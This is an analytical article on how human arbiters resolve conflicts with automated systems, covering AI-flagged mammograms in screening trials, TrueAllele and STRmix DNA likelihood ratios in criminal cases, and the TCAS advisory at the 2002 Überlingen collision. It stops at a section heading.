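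The example assumes that the panel can pick out the AI's few correct flags by eye. The 19 cancers that only the AI flagged may have been visible to the panel, since Dembrower and colleagues report that the AI's outline matched the site of the tumour in every one. But a panel could not have recognised a cancer that left no sign a radiologist can see. The team cautioned, in a comment quoted by AuntMinnie, that a low recall rate might reflect "image signs that are less obvious for a radiologist" rather than mistrust of the AI.

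Dembrower and colleagues had earlier offered another explanation. They thought the panel was more inclined to clear a woman when only the AI had flagged her examination, because the panel knew that two human readers had found nothing. That would still be source favouring if the panel gave the two readers more weight than their record deserved, but it would be a preference for human readers in general and need not involve any particular suspicion of software.

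To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what happened to the women the panels cleared. Only the AI had flagged about 1,800 of them, and only one radiologist had flagged another 1,595. None of these women had a biopsy after screening, so the cancer counts in the table are minimums. If about 61 of the 1,800 had cancer, the average woman cleared after an AI flag was at as much risk as the average woman recalled after a radiologist's flag. Far fewer cancers would be enough to show that the panels favoured radiologists' flags if those cancers were concentrated among the women with high AI scores, which the panels could see.

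The team planned to follow up after 23 months to count interval cancers, but the 2025 analysis still described this as future work. The team does not appear to have published the results by December 2026. In the study by Warren and colleagues, most of the cancers that arbiters wrongly cleared after an AI flag were interval or next-round cancers, which the Stockholm counts do not include.

Interval cancer results are also available for another Swedish trial, MASAI, but it used AI differently. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, the software sorted mammograms into single or double reading and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. Over two years, 82 of the 53,043 women in the AI group had interval cancers, compared with 93 of the 52,872 in the control group. *AI-assisted mammography matches standard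 double reading in major screening trial* (epocrates, 2026) gives the ratio of the two rates as 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a reduction, no change or a small increase. The comparison is reassuring about AI support as a whole, but it doesn't measure how panels treat a flag that only the AI has raised.

### AI as a third reader in Germany

A second set of panel decisions comes from a German screening unit that used a different AI product. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) enrolled 15,372 women between August 2023 and February 2024 and analysed the results of the 15,356 who were not lost to follow-up. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If either radiologist flagged the case, or the AI gave it the top risk score of 10, it went to a meeting of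 two readers and a programme director, who could see the AI's result and any earlier images. The conflict was again between one automated system and two people.

With the AI's flags included, the meetings considered 2,264 cases instead of 1,403, recalled 838 women instead of 689, and found 115 cancers instead of 105. By subtraction, only the AI had flagged 861 of the cases. The meetings recalled 149 of these women (17%), and ten had cancer. The same method gives 1,041 cases that one or both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not. The meetings recalled 414 of these women (40%), and 13 had cancer.

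The German results point in the same direction as Stockholm's. Panels were more willing to recall a woman on a human flag, and the women they recalled on an AI flag were more likely to have cancer (6.7% against 3.1%). But in Germany both kinds of flag led to about 1.2 cancers per 100 flags, so the AI's flags were no better than the radiologists'. The human flags also include cases in which both radiologists agreed, which a panel would probably take more seriously. Taken alone, the German figures are only weak evidence that panels favour radiologists over the AI.

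The types of tumour involved might give an arbiter a sensible reason to lean towards the human. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI caught were of a slow-growing type, and Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge the concern that some such tumours would never have harmed the woman. The 13 cancers that the AI missed included four triple-negative ones, an aggressive type that is harder to treat. If that pattern held in larger numbers, wrongly dismissing a radiologist's flag would on average do more harm than wrongly dismissing the AI's, and treating the two equally would be the wrong standard. However, these groups are very small, and Lehnen and colleagues describe their findings on tumour types as hypotheses to test.

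### The Strasbourg experiment

In screening data, the AI and the radiologists flag different women, so the source of a flag is always confounded with the finding it marks. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tried to separate the two by random assignment. They used mammograms from 220 women at a Strasbourg breast centre, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system each acted as first reader. Four other radiologists, as second readers, then made the final decision on every woman.

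For each second reader, a computer randomly assigned half the cases to a human first reader and half to the AI. Separately, it randomly decided whether to tell the second reader which one had read the case. All marks appeared as identical boxes, which the second reader could accept, dismiss or add to. This is not quite arbitration, because there was no independent second opinion before the final decision. The conflict was between the first reader's marks and the second reader's own judgment.

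Each of the four second readers assessed both breasts of every woman, which gave 1,760 decisions. The next table compares the first readers' results with the final ones.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 83.6% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Final decision after an AI first reading | 85.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Radiologists alone, on average | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Final decision after a human first reading | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

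(The paper's abstract presents 80.8% and 85.0% as the first readers' own accuracy, but the results section shows that they are the final figures.)

Final decisions were worse overall when the AI read first, mainly because, at the threshold the researchers chose, this AI produced many more false alarms than a radiologist, and the second readers removed only some of them. In the simplest statistical model, the odds of a correct final decision were 25% lower with the AI first.

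Sossavi and colleagues then compared the two kinds of first reader in a model that held the first reader's correctness constant. The odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high after an AI reading as after a human one (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). Second readers corrected a larger share of the AI's errors than of their colleagues' errors, but overall accuracy was still lower with the AI because it made far more errors.

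This could mean that radiologists are more sceptical of an AI, or that the AI's mistakes were easier to recognise, since errors can differ in difficulty even when correctness is held constant. The second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large benign calcifications, which radiologists learn to dismiss, but only 21% of those about benign masses. When a radiologist raises a false alarm, the finding has already misled one radiologist and may well mislead another.

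The hidden-identity cases could help to decide between these explanations. If the advantage after an AI reading was just as large when second readers did not know the source, the label cannot have caused it. The published models don't separate the cases in that way, but the 13 correct cancer flags that second readers dismissed provide a hint. All 13 came from the AI, which is very unlikely to be chance, yet the second reader knew the source in only seven of them. Something about the marks themselves, such as badly drawn boxes or small, faint tumours, seems to have mattered more than the label. Some readers may also have guessed which boxes were the AI's.

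Telling second readers whether the first reader was a colleague or the AI did improve their decisions. They corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of readings when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not. These must be shares of all readings, not of errors, because second readers corrected almost half of the first readers' errors overall (213 of 446). Sossavi and colleagues interpret the increase as closer scrutiny of the AI. But they estimated a single effect of disclosure for both kinds of first reader, so knowing that the first reader was a colleague may also have helped. The second readers had also received a summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures before they began, which gave them information about when to doubt it that an arbiter in an ordinary clinic may not have.

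### When radiologists follow a wrong AI

Earlier experiments had suggested the opposite. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories of suspicion and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inside Precision Medicine reported that when the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones fell to less than 20%. The finding made automation bias a standard worry about AI in mammography. In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch proposed remedies that included showing users the probability behind each output and making them feel accountable for their own decisions.

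Later experiments suggest that whether radiologists side with the AI depends heavily on whether it raises a false alarm or misses a cancer. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three Swedish radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then with it at least six weeks later. With the AI, the readers withdrew a suspicion 168 times and added one only six times. Of the withdrawals, 111 were correct and 57 dismissed a real cancer. Ordinary inconsistency between two readings should have produced changes in both directions, so it cannot explain this imbalance. But the AI flagged far fewer examinations than the readers had flagged without it, so they had more opportunities to withdraw a suspicion in agreement with it than to add one.

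*Automation bias in action*, a British eye-tracking study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues published in July 2026, separates the two kinds of AI error more directly. It tested ten NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported that in 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. In 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. So the readers followed the AI when it missed cancers but resisted its false alarms.

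Eye tracking showed that, with the AI's mistaken all-clear on screen, the readers made about 6% fewer fixations per second, and each fixation was about 4% shorter. These changes are small compared with the drop in sensitivity. Unless the readers mainly reduced their attention to the tumours, many of them must have looked at the tumours and still accepted the AI's answer, which is the strong form of automation bias.

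The distinction removes much of the apparent conflict with Stockholm. When only the AI has flagged a woman, the panel is judging an alarm, which radiologists seem ready to reject. When only a radiologist has flagged her, the AI has given an all-clear, and an arbiter may give that too much weight. The Stockholm panels recalled 14.2% of women flagged by one radiologist alone and 38.6% of those flagged by one radiologist and the AI, so the AI's all-clear, or something associated with it, clearly affected their decisions. Giving it some weight was reasonable, because the cancer yield was also about 20 times lower when the AI had not flagged the woman. Whether the panels gave it too much weight will depend, again, on outcomes among the women they cleared.

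Whether radiologists see the AI's advice before or after forming an opinion seems to matter less. In an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before and 33.9% when they saw it after, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. A common suggestion for avoiding automation bias is to make radiologists commit to an answer first, but that would have prevented very little of it here. Both rates fell by roughly half when the AI explained its output.

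The rate of false alarms is a more likely influence. In Stockholm, about 99 of every 100 AI-only flags led to no cancer diagnosis, and in Strasbourg 304 of the 420 areas the AI marked were false alarms. People who work with such a system have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false, but they may then miss the rare real one. No study here varied the false-alarm rate while keeping everything else the same. The proportion of cancers in a test also changes how people read. Without AI, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' readers had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67%, compared with 61% and 98% when the hospital's radiologists first read the same mammograms in ordinary screening. Findings from Strasbourg, where 39% of the women had cancer, may therefore not transfer to a clinic where fewer than 1% do.

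Readers in experiments also usually work alone with the AI, whereas a screening panel knows what its colleagues thought. If Dembrower and colleagues are right that two human all-clears nudged the Stockholm panels against recall, a single all-clear should do so less. Imaging Technology News (2024), reporting on an announcement by the AI's manufacturer, said that the AI had since replaced one of the Stockholm hospital's two human readers, so an AI-only flag there now contradicts one radiologist instead of two. If the nudging explanation is correct, panels there should now be recalling more than 4.6% of the women whom only the AI has flagged.

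## Two DNA programs with different answers

Every disagreement in breast screening involved at least one human reader, but in forensic laboratories two programs can analyse DNA from the same object and disagree about whether a suspect's DNA is there. Laboratories rely on these programs for samples too complex for an analyst to interpret by eye, so the people who have to settle the conflict usually cannot work out the answer themselves.

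### How a program weighs a DNA mixture

A DNA mixture is a sample that contains DNA from two or more people. *Developments in forensic DNA analysis* reports that laboratories find more mixtures as their tests become more sensitive, including on objects that people have only handled. The laboratory copies the DNA at about 20 places, called loci, where people differ in how often a short sequence repeats. Everyone has two versions, or alleles, at each locus, and analysts name them by the number of repeats, such as 14 or 16. A machine shows each allele as a peak, which is taller when there is more DNA.

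In a faint sample, some real alleles are missing (drop-out) and some stray ones appear (drop-in). Copying also produces small false peaks, called stutter, beside the real ones. Probabilistic genotyping software tries many combinations of possible contributors, works out what peaks each would produce, and gives more weight to those that fit the data. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the two most common programs in the United States are TrueAllele, made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, from the New Zealand research institute ESR.

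Both programs report a likelihood ratio, not a probability of guilt. The ratio is the probability of the data if the suspect contributed to the mixture, divided by their probability if an unknown person contributed instead. A ratio above 1 supports the suspect's presence in the mixture, and one below 1 counts against it.

Suppose 10% of the alleles at one locus in a population are 14s and 20% are 16s. A clean sample from one person shows a 14 and a 16, and the suspect has both. If the sample is his, these peaks are certain to appear. A random stranger has the same pair with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the ratio is 1/0.04 = 25. If a second independent locus also gives 25, the combined ratio is 25 × 25 = 625, and with 20 loci it can reach the trillions.

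Suppose the sample is faint and only the 14 appears. If the suspect contributed, his 16 must have dropped out. If any allele has a 10% chance of dropping out, the probability of this result from him is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A stranger could produce the same result by having two 14s, or by having one 14 and losing the other allele. The total probability of that is about 0.026. The ratio is 3.4, which is evidence that the suspect contributed. If the chance of drop-out is only 1%, the ratio becomes 0.84, which is weak evidence that he did not.

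Real programs show the same sensitivity. Matthews, Northup and colleagues (2020), in *When Trusted Black Boxes Don't Agree*, varied the drop-out setting in LRmix, an open-source program. This moved the average likelihood ratio for people who had contributed DNA from one side of 1 to the other.

### The Thompson case

William Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, described a federal criminal case in which both programs analysed the same item. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 in favour of the defendant not being a contributor, while TrueAllele gave one between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

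*A Black Box, a Guilty Plea, and an Uncertain Truth*, Michael Dean Thompson's article for Criminal Legal News, reported that police in Southern California stopped the defendant's car in 2016 and said that two bags of methamphetamine had slipped from under his arms. The defence asked for DNA tests on the drug packaging. The sample contained 92 picograms of DNA, mostly from a woman, with about 7 picograms from male DNA, roughly the amount in one human cell.

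Both programs favoured the defendant, but TrueAllele did so more strongly, and that difference could lead the same juror to opposite conclusions. Suppose the juror thinks, from the police testimony, that the odds are 100 to 1 that the defendant's DNA is in the mixture. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. After the STRmix result, they are still about 4 to 1 that he contributed, but after TrueAllele's lower figure, they are 12,000 to 1 that he did not.

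Averaging the two likelihood ratios, 1/24 and 1/1,200,000, would not be a neutral compromise, because the result depends on the method. Averaging the ratios themselves gives about 1/48, while averaging their logarithms gives about 1/5,400. Someone would have to choose a method, and that choice would affect the result more than most of the evidence would.

### Why the two ratios differed

Thompson compared the results locus by locus and traced the gap to differences in the thresholds, the programs' model parameters and methods, and their estimates of how much DNA each person had contributed. He also pointed to what he called an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele uses to assign ratios at some loci. An average difference of a factor of 1.7 at each of 21 loci would be enough to produce the 50,000-fold gap between STRmix's figure and TrueAllele's lower one.

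The estimate of each person's share of the DNA affects how much a missing peak matters. If the male contributor left almost no DNA, many of his alleles are expected to be missing, so their absence is weak evidence about who he was. If he left somewhat more, the absence of the defendant's alleles is stronger evidence that the defendant was not the contributor.

The makers of TrueAllele have a simpler explanation. Perlin, Butt and Wilson, in their *Commentary on* Thompson's article, attribute the gap to the amount of data. The laboratory that ran STRmix set a threshold of 40 relative fluorescent units (rfu), the unit of peak height, and the program ignored anything lower. That left 24 peaks at 14 loci. TrueAllele applies no such threshold and used 210 peaks at 21 loci. Perlin and his co-authors ran STRmix again at other thresholds:

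| Program | Threshold (rfu) | Peaks used | Ratio in favour of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRmix | 90 | 11 | 3.35 |
| STRmix, as reported in the case | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| STRmix | 20 | 38 | 30.5 million |
| STRmix | 10 | 54 | 4.8 million |
| TrueAllele, lower figure | None | 210 | 1.2 million |

This is good evidence that the threshold mattered most. Lowering it from 40 to 20 added 14 peaks, which strengthened the result by a factor of more than a million. Choosing between the two reported ratios largely means deciding whether to trust a few very faint peaks.

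STRmix's ratio fell by a factor of six when the threshold dropped from 20 to 10, although the program had more peaks, so the table does not show that more data always produces a stronger or better answer. Comparing 210 peaks with 24 also exaggerates the difference in useful information. Two people can have at most four different alleles at a locus, or 84 across 21 loci, so at least 126 of TrueAllele's 210 peaks must have been something else, such as stutter or noise. TrueAllele models those peaks instead of discarding them, and its result depends on how well it does so.

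Perlin and colleagues also deny that the procedure was ad hoc. They say it sets a minimum likelihood ratio based on a study of drop-out. A minimum can make a large difference because the program multiplies the results from all the loci, so one very small number can outweigh the rest.

Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2024), who include John Buckleton, a developer of STRmix, wrote another *Commentary On* the article. They discuss whether analysts should vary the threshold in real cases or routinely vary the assumed number of contributors, and what to do with several likelihood ratios for one item. They also argue that when a ratio is below 1, the analyst should report its upper bound, the end of the range that least favours exclusion. Criminal Legal News gave the STRmix result as 5 to 24 in the defendant's favour, so under this convention the analyst would report 5.

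Their most practical objection was that knowing whose DNA was on the packaging would reveal little about what anyone had done with it, because there were doubts about how the evidence had been stored and handled. A person can carry a bag without leaving detectable DNA, so even a perfect program might not have settled the case.

None of these experts was a disinterested arbiter. Perlin sells TrueAllele, and Buckleton helped to develop STRmix. In *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin*, Thompson (2023) said he had learnt of the case as a consultant for the prosecution, though he wrote no report and did not testify. A later comparison of the two programs on samples with known contributors provides independent evidence on the threshold.

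### How the case ended

No judge or jury ever chose between the two ratios. According to Cybergenetics' *Reply to nonresponsive Thompson response* (2023), a private laboratory ran STRmix for the defendant, who then asked Cybergenetics to analyse the same data. According to the same reply, the prosecutor challenged the STRmix evidence, but not TrueAllele, at a Daubert hearing, where a federal judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury. *Transforming “inconclusive” results into informative DNA evidence* (Perlin, Legler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the challenge failed.

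The prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge and offered a plea agreement, which the court accepted in March 2023. Criminal Legal News reported a sentence of 90 days in jail plus probation. Cybergenetics credits TrueAllele with getting the charge dropped, while Criminal Legal News presents the case as a conviction obtained despite the DNA. Both descriptions fit the known facts. The STRmix result alone might have led to the same agreement, and the only account of the prosecutor's reasons for offering it comes from Cybergenetics.

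According to Criminal Legal News, prosecutors had also asked the analysts to rerun the first program with different thresholds, and the analysts refused. They had a good reason, since a customer who can keep requesting new settings can stop after getting the answer they want. But running the program at a range of thresholds chosen in advance, and reporting every result, would have shown how much the answer depended on the faint peaks without letting either side pick the result it preferred.

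### New York v. Hillary

The two programs in the California case at least agreed on which way the evidence pointed, but in New York v. Hillary, one program gave no usable answer and the other implicated the defendant. After a 12-year-old boy was strangled in Potsdam, New York, in October 2011, police suspected Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had been in a relationship with the boy's mother. According to Catena (2016), in *Decision and Order DNA Analysis Admissibility*, the state police laboratory excluded Hillary from every sample that allowed a comparison except scrapings from the fingernails of the boy's left hand, for which it could neither include nor exclude him.

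Starting in 2013, the laboratory had Cybergenetics analyse the data with TrueAllele, and the result was inconclusive. A grand jury nevertheless indicted Hillary in 2014. In November 2015, a district attorney helping with the prosecution emailed Buckleton to ask whether he could provide "a statistical weight". ESR then ran the data through STRmix. The ratio was 526,000 in favour of Hillary being a contributor, with a lower bound of 335,000, according to STRmix's *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*.

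The makers of STRmix defend this figure. At the laboratory's threshold of 50 rfu, they found 11 alleles across three tests that matched Hillary and none that his DNA could not explain. They estimated the mixture at about 100 parts victim to one part other. A Cybergenetics (2016) slide presentation gave an estimate of 95% to 5%, based on 26 tests, with nine more the following year. So the programs again worked from different data and produced different estimates of the second person's share of the DNA.

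Judge Felix Catena held a hearing under the Frye test, which requires that scientists generally accept a method. He found that they do accept STRmix, but excluded the result because the state police laboratory had never validated the program on its own samples. STRmix needs six settings that depend on the laboratory producing the data. Without them, Catena wrote, Buckleton had to "pick and choose" data from other sources. For example, Buckleton set the drop-in rate to zero. A higher rate would have helped Hillary by allowing that some matching peaks might be strays.

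Catena also excluded an older statistic, the random match probability, which Buckleton himself considered unfair to the defendant on this sample. The prosecution asked Catena to reconsider both decisions, but he refused in *Decision and Order Renew and Reargue DNA* (2016). He acquitted Hillary on 28 September 2016 (Cybergenetics, *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge*, 2016).

Catena found that ESR's use of STRmix did not meet the accreditation rules. He did not decide which program was right, and he would presumably have ruled the same way if TrueAllele had agreed with STRmix. Some later accounts differ from the court's record. Cybergenetics reported that a full analysis "showed he wasn't there", which is stronger than the inconclusive result in the record. *TrueAllele® and STRmix™*, a thesis from the University of California, Davis, states in its abstract that STRmix excluded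 Hillary, which is the opposite of what happened.

### How often the programs conflict

*A tale of two PG systems* (2024) compared TrueAllele and STRmix on 48 samples made to imitate casework, each with two to four contributors, for a total of 152 comparisons between a person and a mixture. The programs reached the same conclusion (supportive, non-supportive or inconclusive) in about 91% of the comparisons. In 12 of the other 14, one program's result was inconclusive, as in Hillary, and in the remaining two the programs contradicted each other. These results give a better estimate of how often the programs disagree than famous disputes do, because people rarely write about cases in which the programs agree.

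The programs agreed less on small amounts of DNA. The logarithm of one program's ratio accounted for over 88% of the variation in the other's across all contributors, but only about 68% for those who had left less than 100 picograms. The man in the California case had left about seven picograms. When the researchers reran STRmix with a lower threshold on seven of the 14 disputed mixtures, its results for low-level contributors moved closer to TrueAllele's but did not match them. This supports Perlin's explanation.

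The 91% figure also depends on where a laboratory sets its thresholds. The programs agreed in the California case if 24 in favour of exclusion counts as non-supportive, but not if it counts as inconclusive. Matthews and colleagues describe another case in which TrueAllele gave an exclusion in the trillions for a fingernail sample, while STRmix gave 666. The laboratory classed that figure as "uninformative", so the sample was strong evidence for the defence under TrueAllele but worthless to it under STRmix. A fuller profile of the victim later raised STRmix's figure only to 1,980.

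Different thresholds cannot explain every conflict between programs. In *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared STRmix with EuroForMix, an open-source program. They used 428 mixtures of known composition and gave both programs the same peaks and population data and the correct number of contributors. They tested 1,257 pairings of a mixture with someone who had contributed to it and 1,257 with someone who had not.

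Some of the ratios still differed by a factor of 1,000 or more. In two of the pairings with a real contributor, STRmix returned a ratio of zero, ruling out someone whose DNA was in the sample. STRmix modeled three kinds of stutter and EuroForMix modeled only one, so EuroForMix had to account for some peaks as drop-in when STRmix could attribute them to stutter.

Differences this large seem to be uncommon. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, reports that the two programs' ratios for mixtures are generally within a factor of ten of each other. The California thesis compared TrueAllele and STRmix on 36 mixtures and found no statistically significant overall difference. But programs can agree on average and still differ greatly in an individual defendant's case.

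### Who settles a conflict

Nobody has the formal job of arbitrating between DNA programs. Analysts, lawyers, judges and jurors each decide part of the question, and those who decide last are usually the least able to examine it.

In principle, the analyst is the best-placed arbiter, able to look at the peaks, check the settings and run the program again. But laboratories do not routinely compare programs in real cases, as Matthews and colleagues point out, so most analysts never learn that another program would have given a different answer. Even an analyst with both results may have no independent way to decide whether a faint peak is DNA or noise.

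The lawyers decide whether to pay for a second analysis and what to do with it, so this is open arbitration by people with an interest in the outcome. In both cases above, a side with a weak or inconclusive result obtained a stronger one from the other program. Each decision was reasonable for that side, but making a habit of it biases the results. Suppose two programs each wrongly implicate one innocent suspect in 100, and their errors are independent. A prosecutor who tries the second program whenever the first fails to implicate the suspect will wrongly implicate about two in 100.

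Judges control which results a jury may hear. They can examine validation studies and question experts, but they usually rule on whether a method is acceptable, not on whether its answer is correct. In *The People v. John Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a finding that TrueAllele's approach, including its use of faint peaks, is generally accepted. Catena had already found STRmix generally accepted. Both programs therefore pass the general acceptance test, so it can't resolve a disagreement between them.

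A more useful question for judges is whether the published studies cover samples like the one in the case, with similar amounts of DNA, numbers of contributors and mixture proportions. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology recommended this check in 2017, and Thompson quotes the recommendation in his reply to Perlin. A judge who follows it could reject a program for a sample with one cell's worth of male DNA and accept the same program for a bloodstain.

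Courts have recently split on whether to exclude STRmix evidence. In *United States v. Ortiz* (2024), a federal court in San Diego excluded STRmix evidence about a gun. The defence had argued that the sample probably contained DNA from at least six people, according to FindLaw's text of the order. In New Jersey, Judge Lemieux (2025) refused to exclude STRmix evidence. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Reliability Upheld in Over 50 Admissibility Challenges* (2026) advertises a long record of success for its own program, but winning an admissibility challenge does not show that a particular ratio was right.

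Defendants do not always get to examine the software. Justia's *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* reports that an appeal court told a trial judge to deny a murder defendant's request for the STRmix program, its source code and ESR's validation studies. Two other judges allowed defendants to investigate TrueAllele, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). Examining the software might reveal a programming error, but it would not settle a disagreement about faint peaks when both programs are working as intended.

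When a judge admits a contested result, the jury has to decide how much to believe it. In *United States of America v. Ravel Mills*, a murder case, a Washington court allowed the defence to use a TrueAllele exclusion because the prosecution's objections "go to weight, not admissibility". The objections were serious because, in a validation study, TrueAllele had given ratios below 1 to seven of 20 people who had contributed between 1% and 5% of a mixture. One of the contributors it distinguished from Mills had left only about 2%.

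Perlin and colleagues reply that a simple error rate ignores how strong each result is. The most extreme of the seven wrong exclusions was about 3,000 to 1, while the result for the 2% contributor in Mills was about 160 billion to 1. That does make the Mills result look much safer than a 35% error rate suggests. But seven errors are too few to show how extreme a wrong exclusion can be, and most jurors would probably need help to follow this argument.

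Jurors can also weigh the DNA against other evidence, which no program does. Cybergenetics' *United States v Travion Anderson* reports that TrueAllele excluded the defendant in a Los Angeles gun case by about 4,000 to 1. An analyst testified to this in May 2025, and the jury convicted the defendant the next day. Police claimed to have seen a suspect hide the gun. The verdict does not show whether the jurors distrusted the program or believed both it and the police. Both could be right, because someone can touch a gun without leaving detectable DNA.

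### Why similar defendants may fare differently

The police laboratory in Los Angeles had found the mixture too complex to interpret. In Mills, the first review could not interpret the minor contributors either. The defense could offer the jury an exclusion from those contributors only because the city's public defender service had asked Cybergenetics for another analysis.

The outcome therefore depends partly on which laboratory receives the sample, what threshold it uses and whether anyone pays for a second analysis, so similar cases can end differently. Riman and colleagues suggest using a second program as a check, especially for faint samples and minor contributors. If laboratories did this for every sample below a set amount of DNA and disclosed both results, neither side could choose when to seek a second result. Courts would then see many more conflicts and would need a way to resolve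 them beyond approving both programs.

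## Conflicting collision instructions in the cockpit

An airline crew that hears "climb" from one source and "descend" from another has about half a minute to choose between them, whereas lawyers had years to argue over the two DNA results in the California case. The crew's choice also affects the people in the oncoming aircraft. Aviation rules once left much of this choice to the pilot. A fixed rule replaced that discretion after a collision over southern Germany in 2002, but pilots do not always follow it.

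### How TCAS pairs a climb with a descent

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works on board an aircraft, independently of air traffic control. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to track their distance, bearing and altitude. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), on the 2002 collision, by the German accident bureau BFU, describes how TCAS issues warnings. Every second, the system recalculates the time left until the closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, it announces "traffic, traffic" when that time drops below 48 seconds and issues a resolution advisory when it drops below 35 seconds. A resolution advisory is an instruction about vertical speed, such as "climb, climb", and never includes a turn. A standard climb or descent advisory requires 1,500 feet per minute and is based on the pilot starting the manoeuvre within five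 seconds.

If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one instructs its crew to climb and the other instructs its crew to descend. Each advisory is safe only if the other crew follows its own. A pilot who descends against a climb advisory enters the airspace that TCAS has assigned to the other aircraft. By contrast, a radiologist who overrules an AI on one mammogram does not make its reading of another mammogram wrong.

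If each crew independently obeys TCAS 90% of the time and does the opposite 10% of the time, the chance that exactly one crew obeys, which sends both aircraft in the same direction, is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. A small amount of discretion in each cockpit therefore produces a larger risk for the pair. The example somewhat exaggerates the danger, because a crew that ignores an advisory may stay level, and the other aircraft's manoeuvre then still creates some separation.

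### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at about 36,000 feet, on crossing paths near the German town of Überlingen, and the same controller in Zurich was responsible for them. The conflict was between an automated system and this human controller. BFU reconstructed the last 50 seconds from the flight recorders, radio recordings and stored TCAS data:

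| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | The pilot pushes the nose down just as TCAS announces "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 34 | | The pilot has switched off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 30 | The pilot pulls back, and the descent stops getting steeper | |
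| 29 | The controller repeats the order, and the crew acknowledge it | |
| 27 | The pilot pushes forward again | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent", and the pilot does so |
| 13 | | The crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

An instructor in the Tupolev's right-hand seat, whom BFU considered the pilot in command, decided which instruction to follow. He had asked for the descent while the controller was still speaking, so the aircraft was already starting down when TCAS issued the climb advisory. A copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The pilot at the controls may have hesitated, since he pulled back slightly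 three seconds later.

Then the controller repeated the order. The repetition added no independent evidence, because it came from the same source and the controller did not know about the climb advisory. TCAS could in principle send its advisories to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated that link. The controller also said that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was ahead to the left. While he was speaking, the Tupolev's navigator said that the other aircraft would pass beneath them, which was a good reason not to descend.

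The crew could not have known how overstretched the controller was. He was working alone at two workstations on different frequencies while a colleague rested, an arrangement that management had tolerated for years. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and telephoned Zurich 11 times, but could not get through.

The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller's plan and the other followed TCAS's. Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed that far below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev would have gained roughly 700 feet in a standard climb while the Boeing descended 1,100.

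### What the manuals said

In 2002, a pilot could have found written support for following either the controller or the collision avoidance system, TCAS. One document from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets world standards, let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. Another said that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow an advisory that contradicted the controller.

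The Tupolev's manual was also unclear. One passage said that the most important ways to avoid a collision were to keep a visual lookout and to carry out the controller's instructions correctly, and described TCAS as an additional instrument. Another prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. The controller's order to descend also matched a Russian right-of-way rule, under which a pilot who saw another aircraft on the left at the same level should descend. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left.

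The Boeing operator's manual said that pilots should never manoeuvre against an advisory, and the Boeing crew had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The Tupolev crew had passed a TCAS course but had not trained with TCAS in a simulator, and their airline said they had never faced an advisory in flight. The BFU listed the incomplete and partly contradictory regulations among the causes of the accident, along with the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending.

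### The rule today and how well pilots follow it

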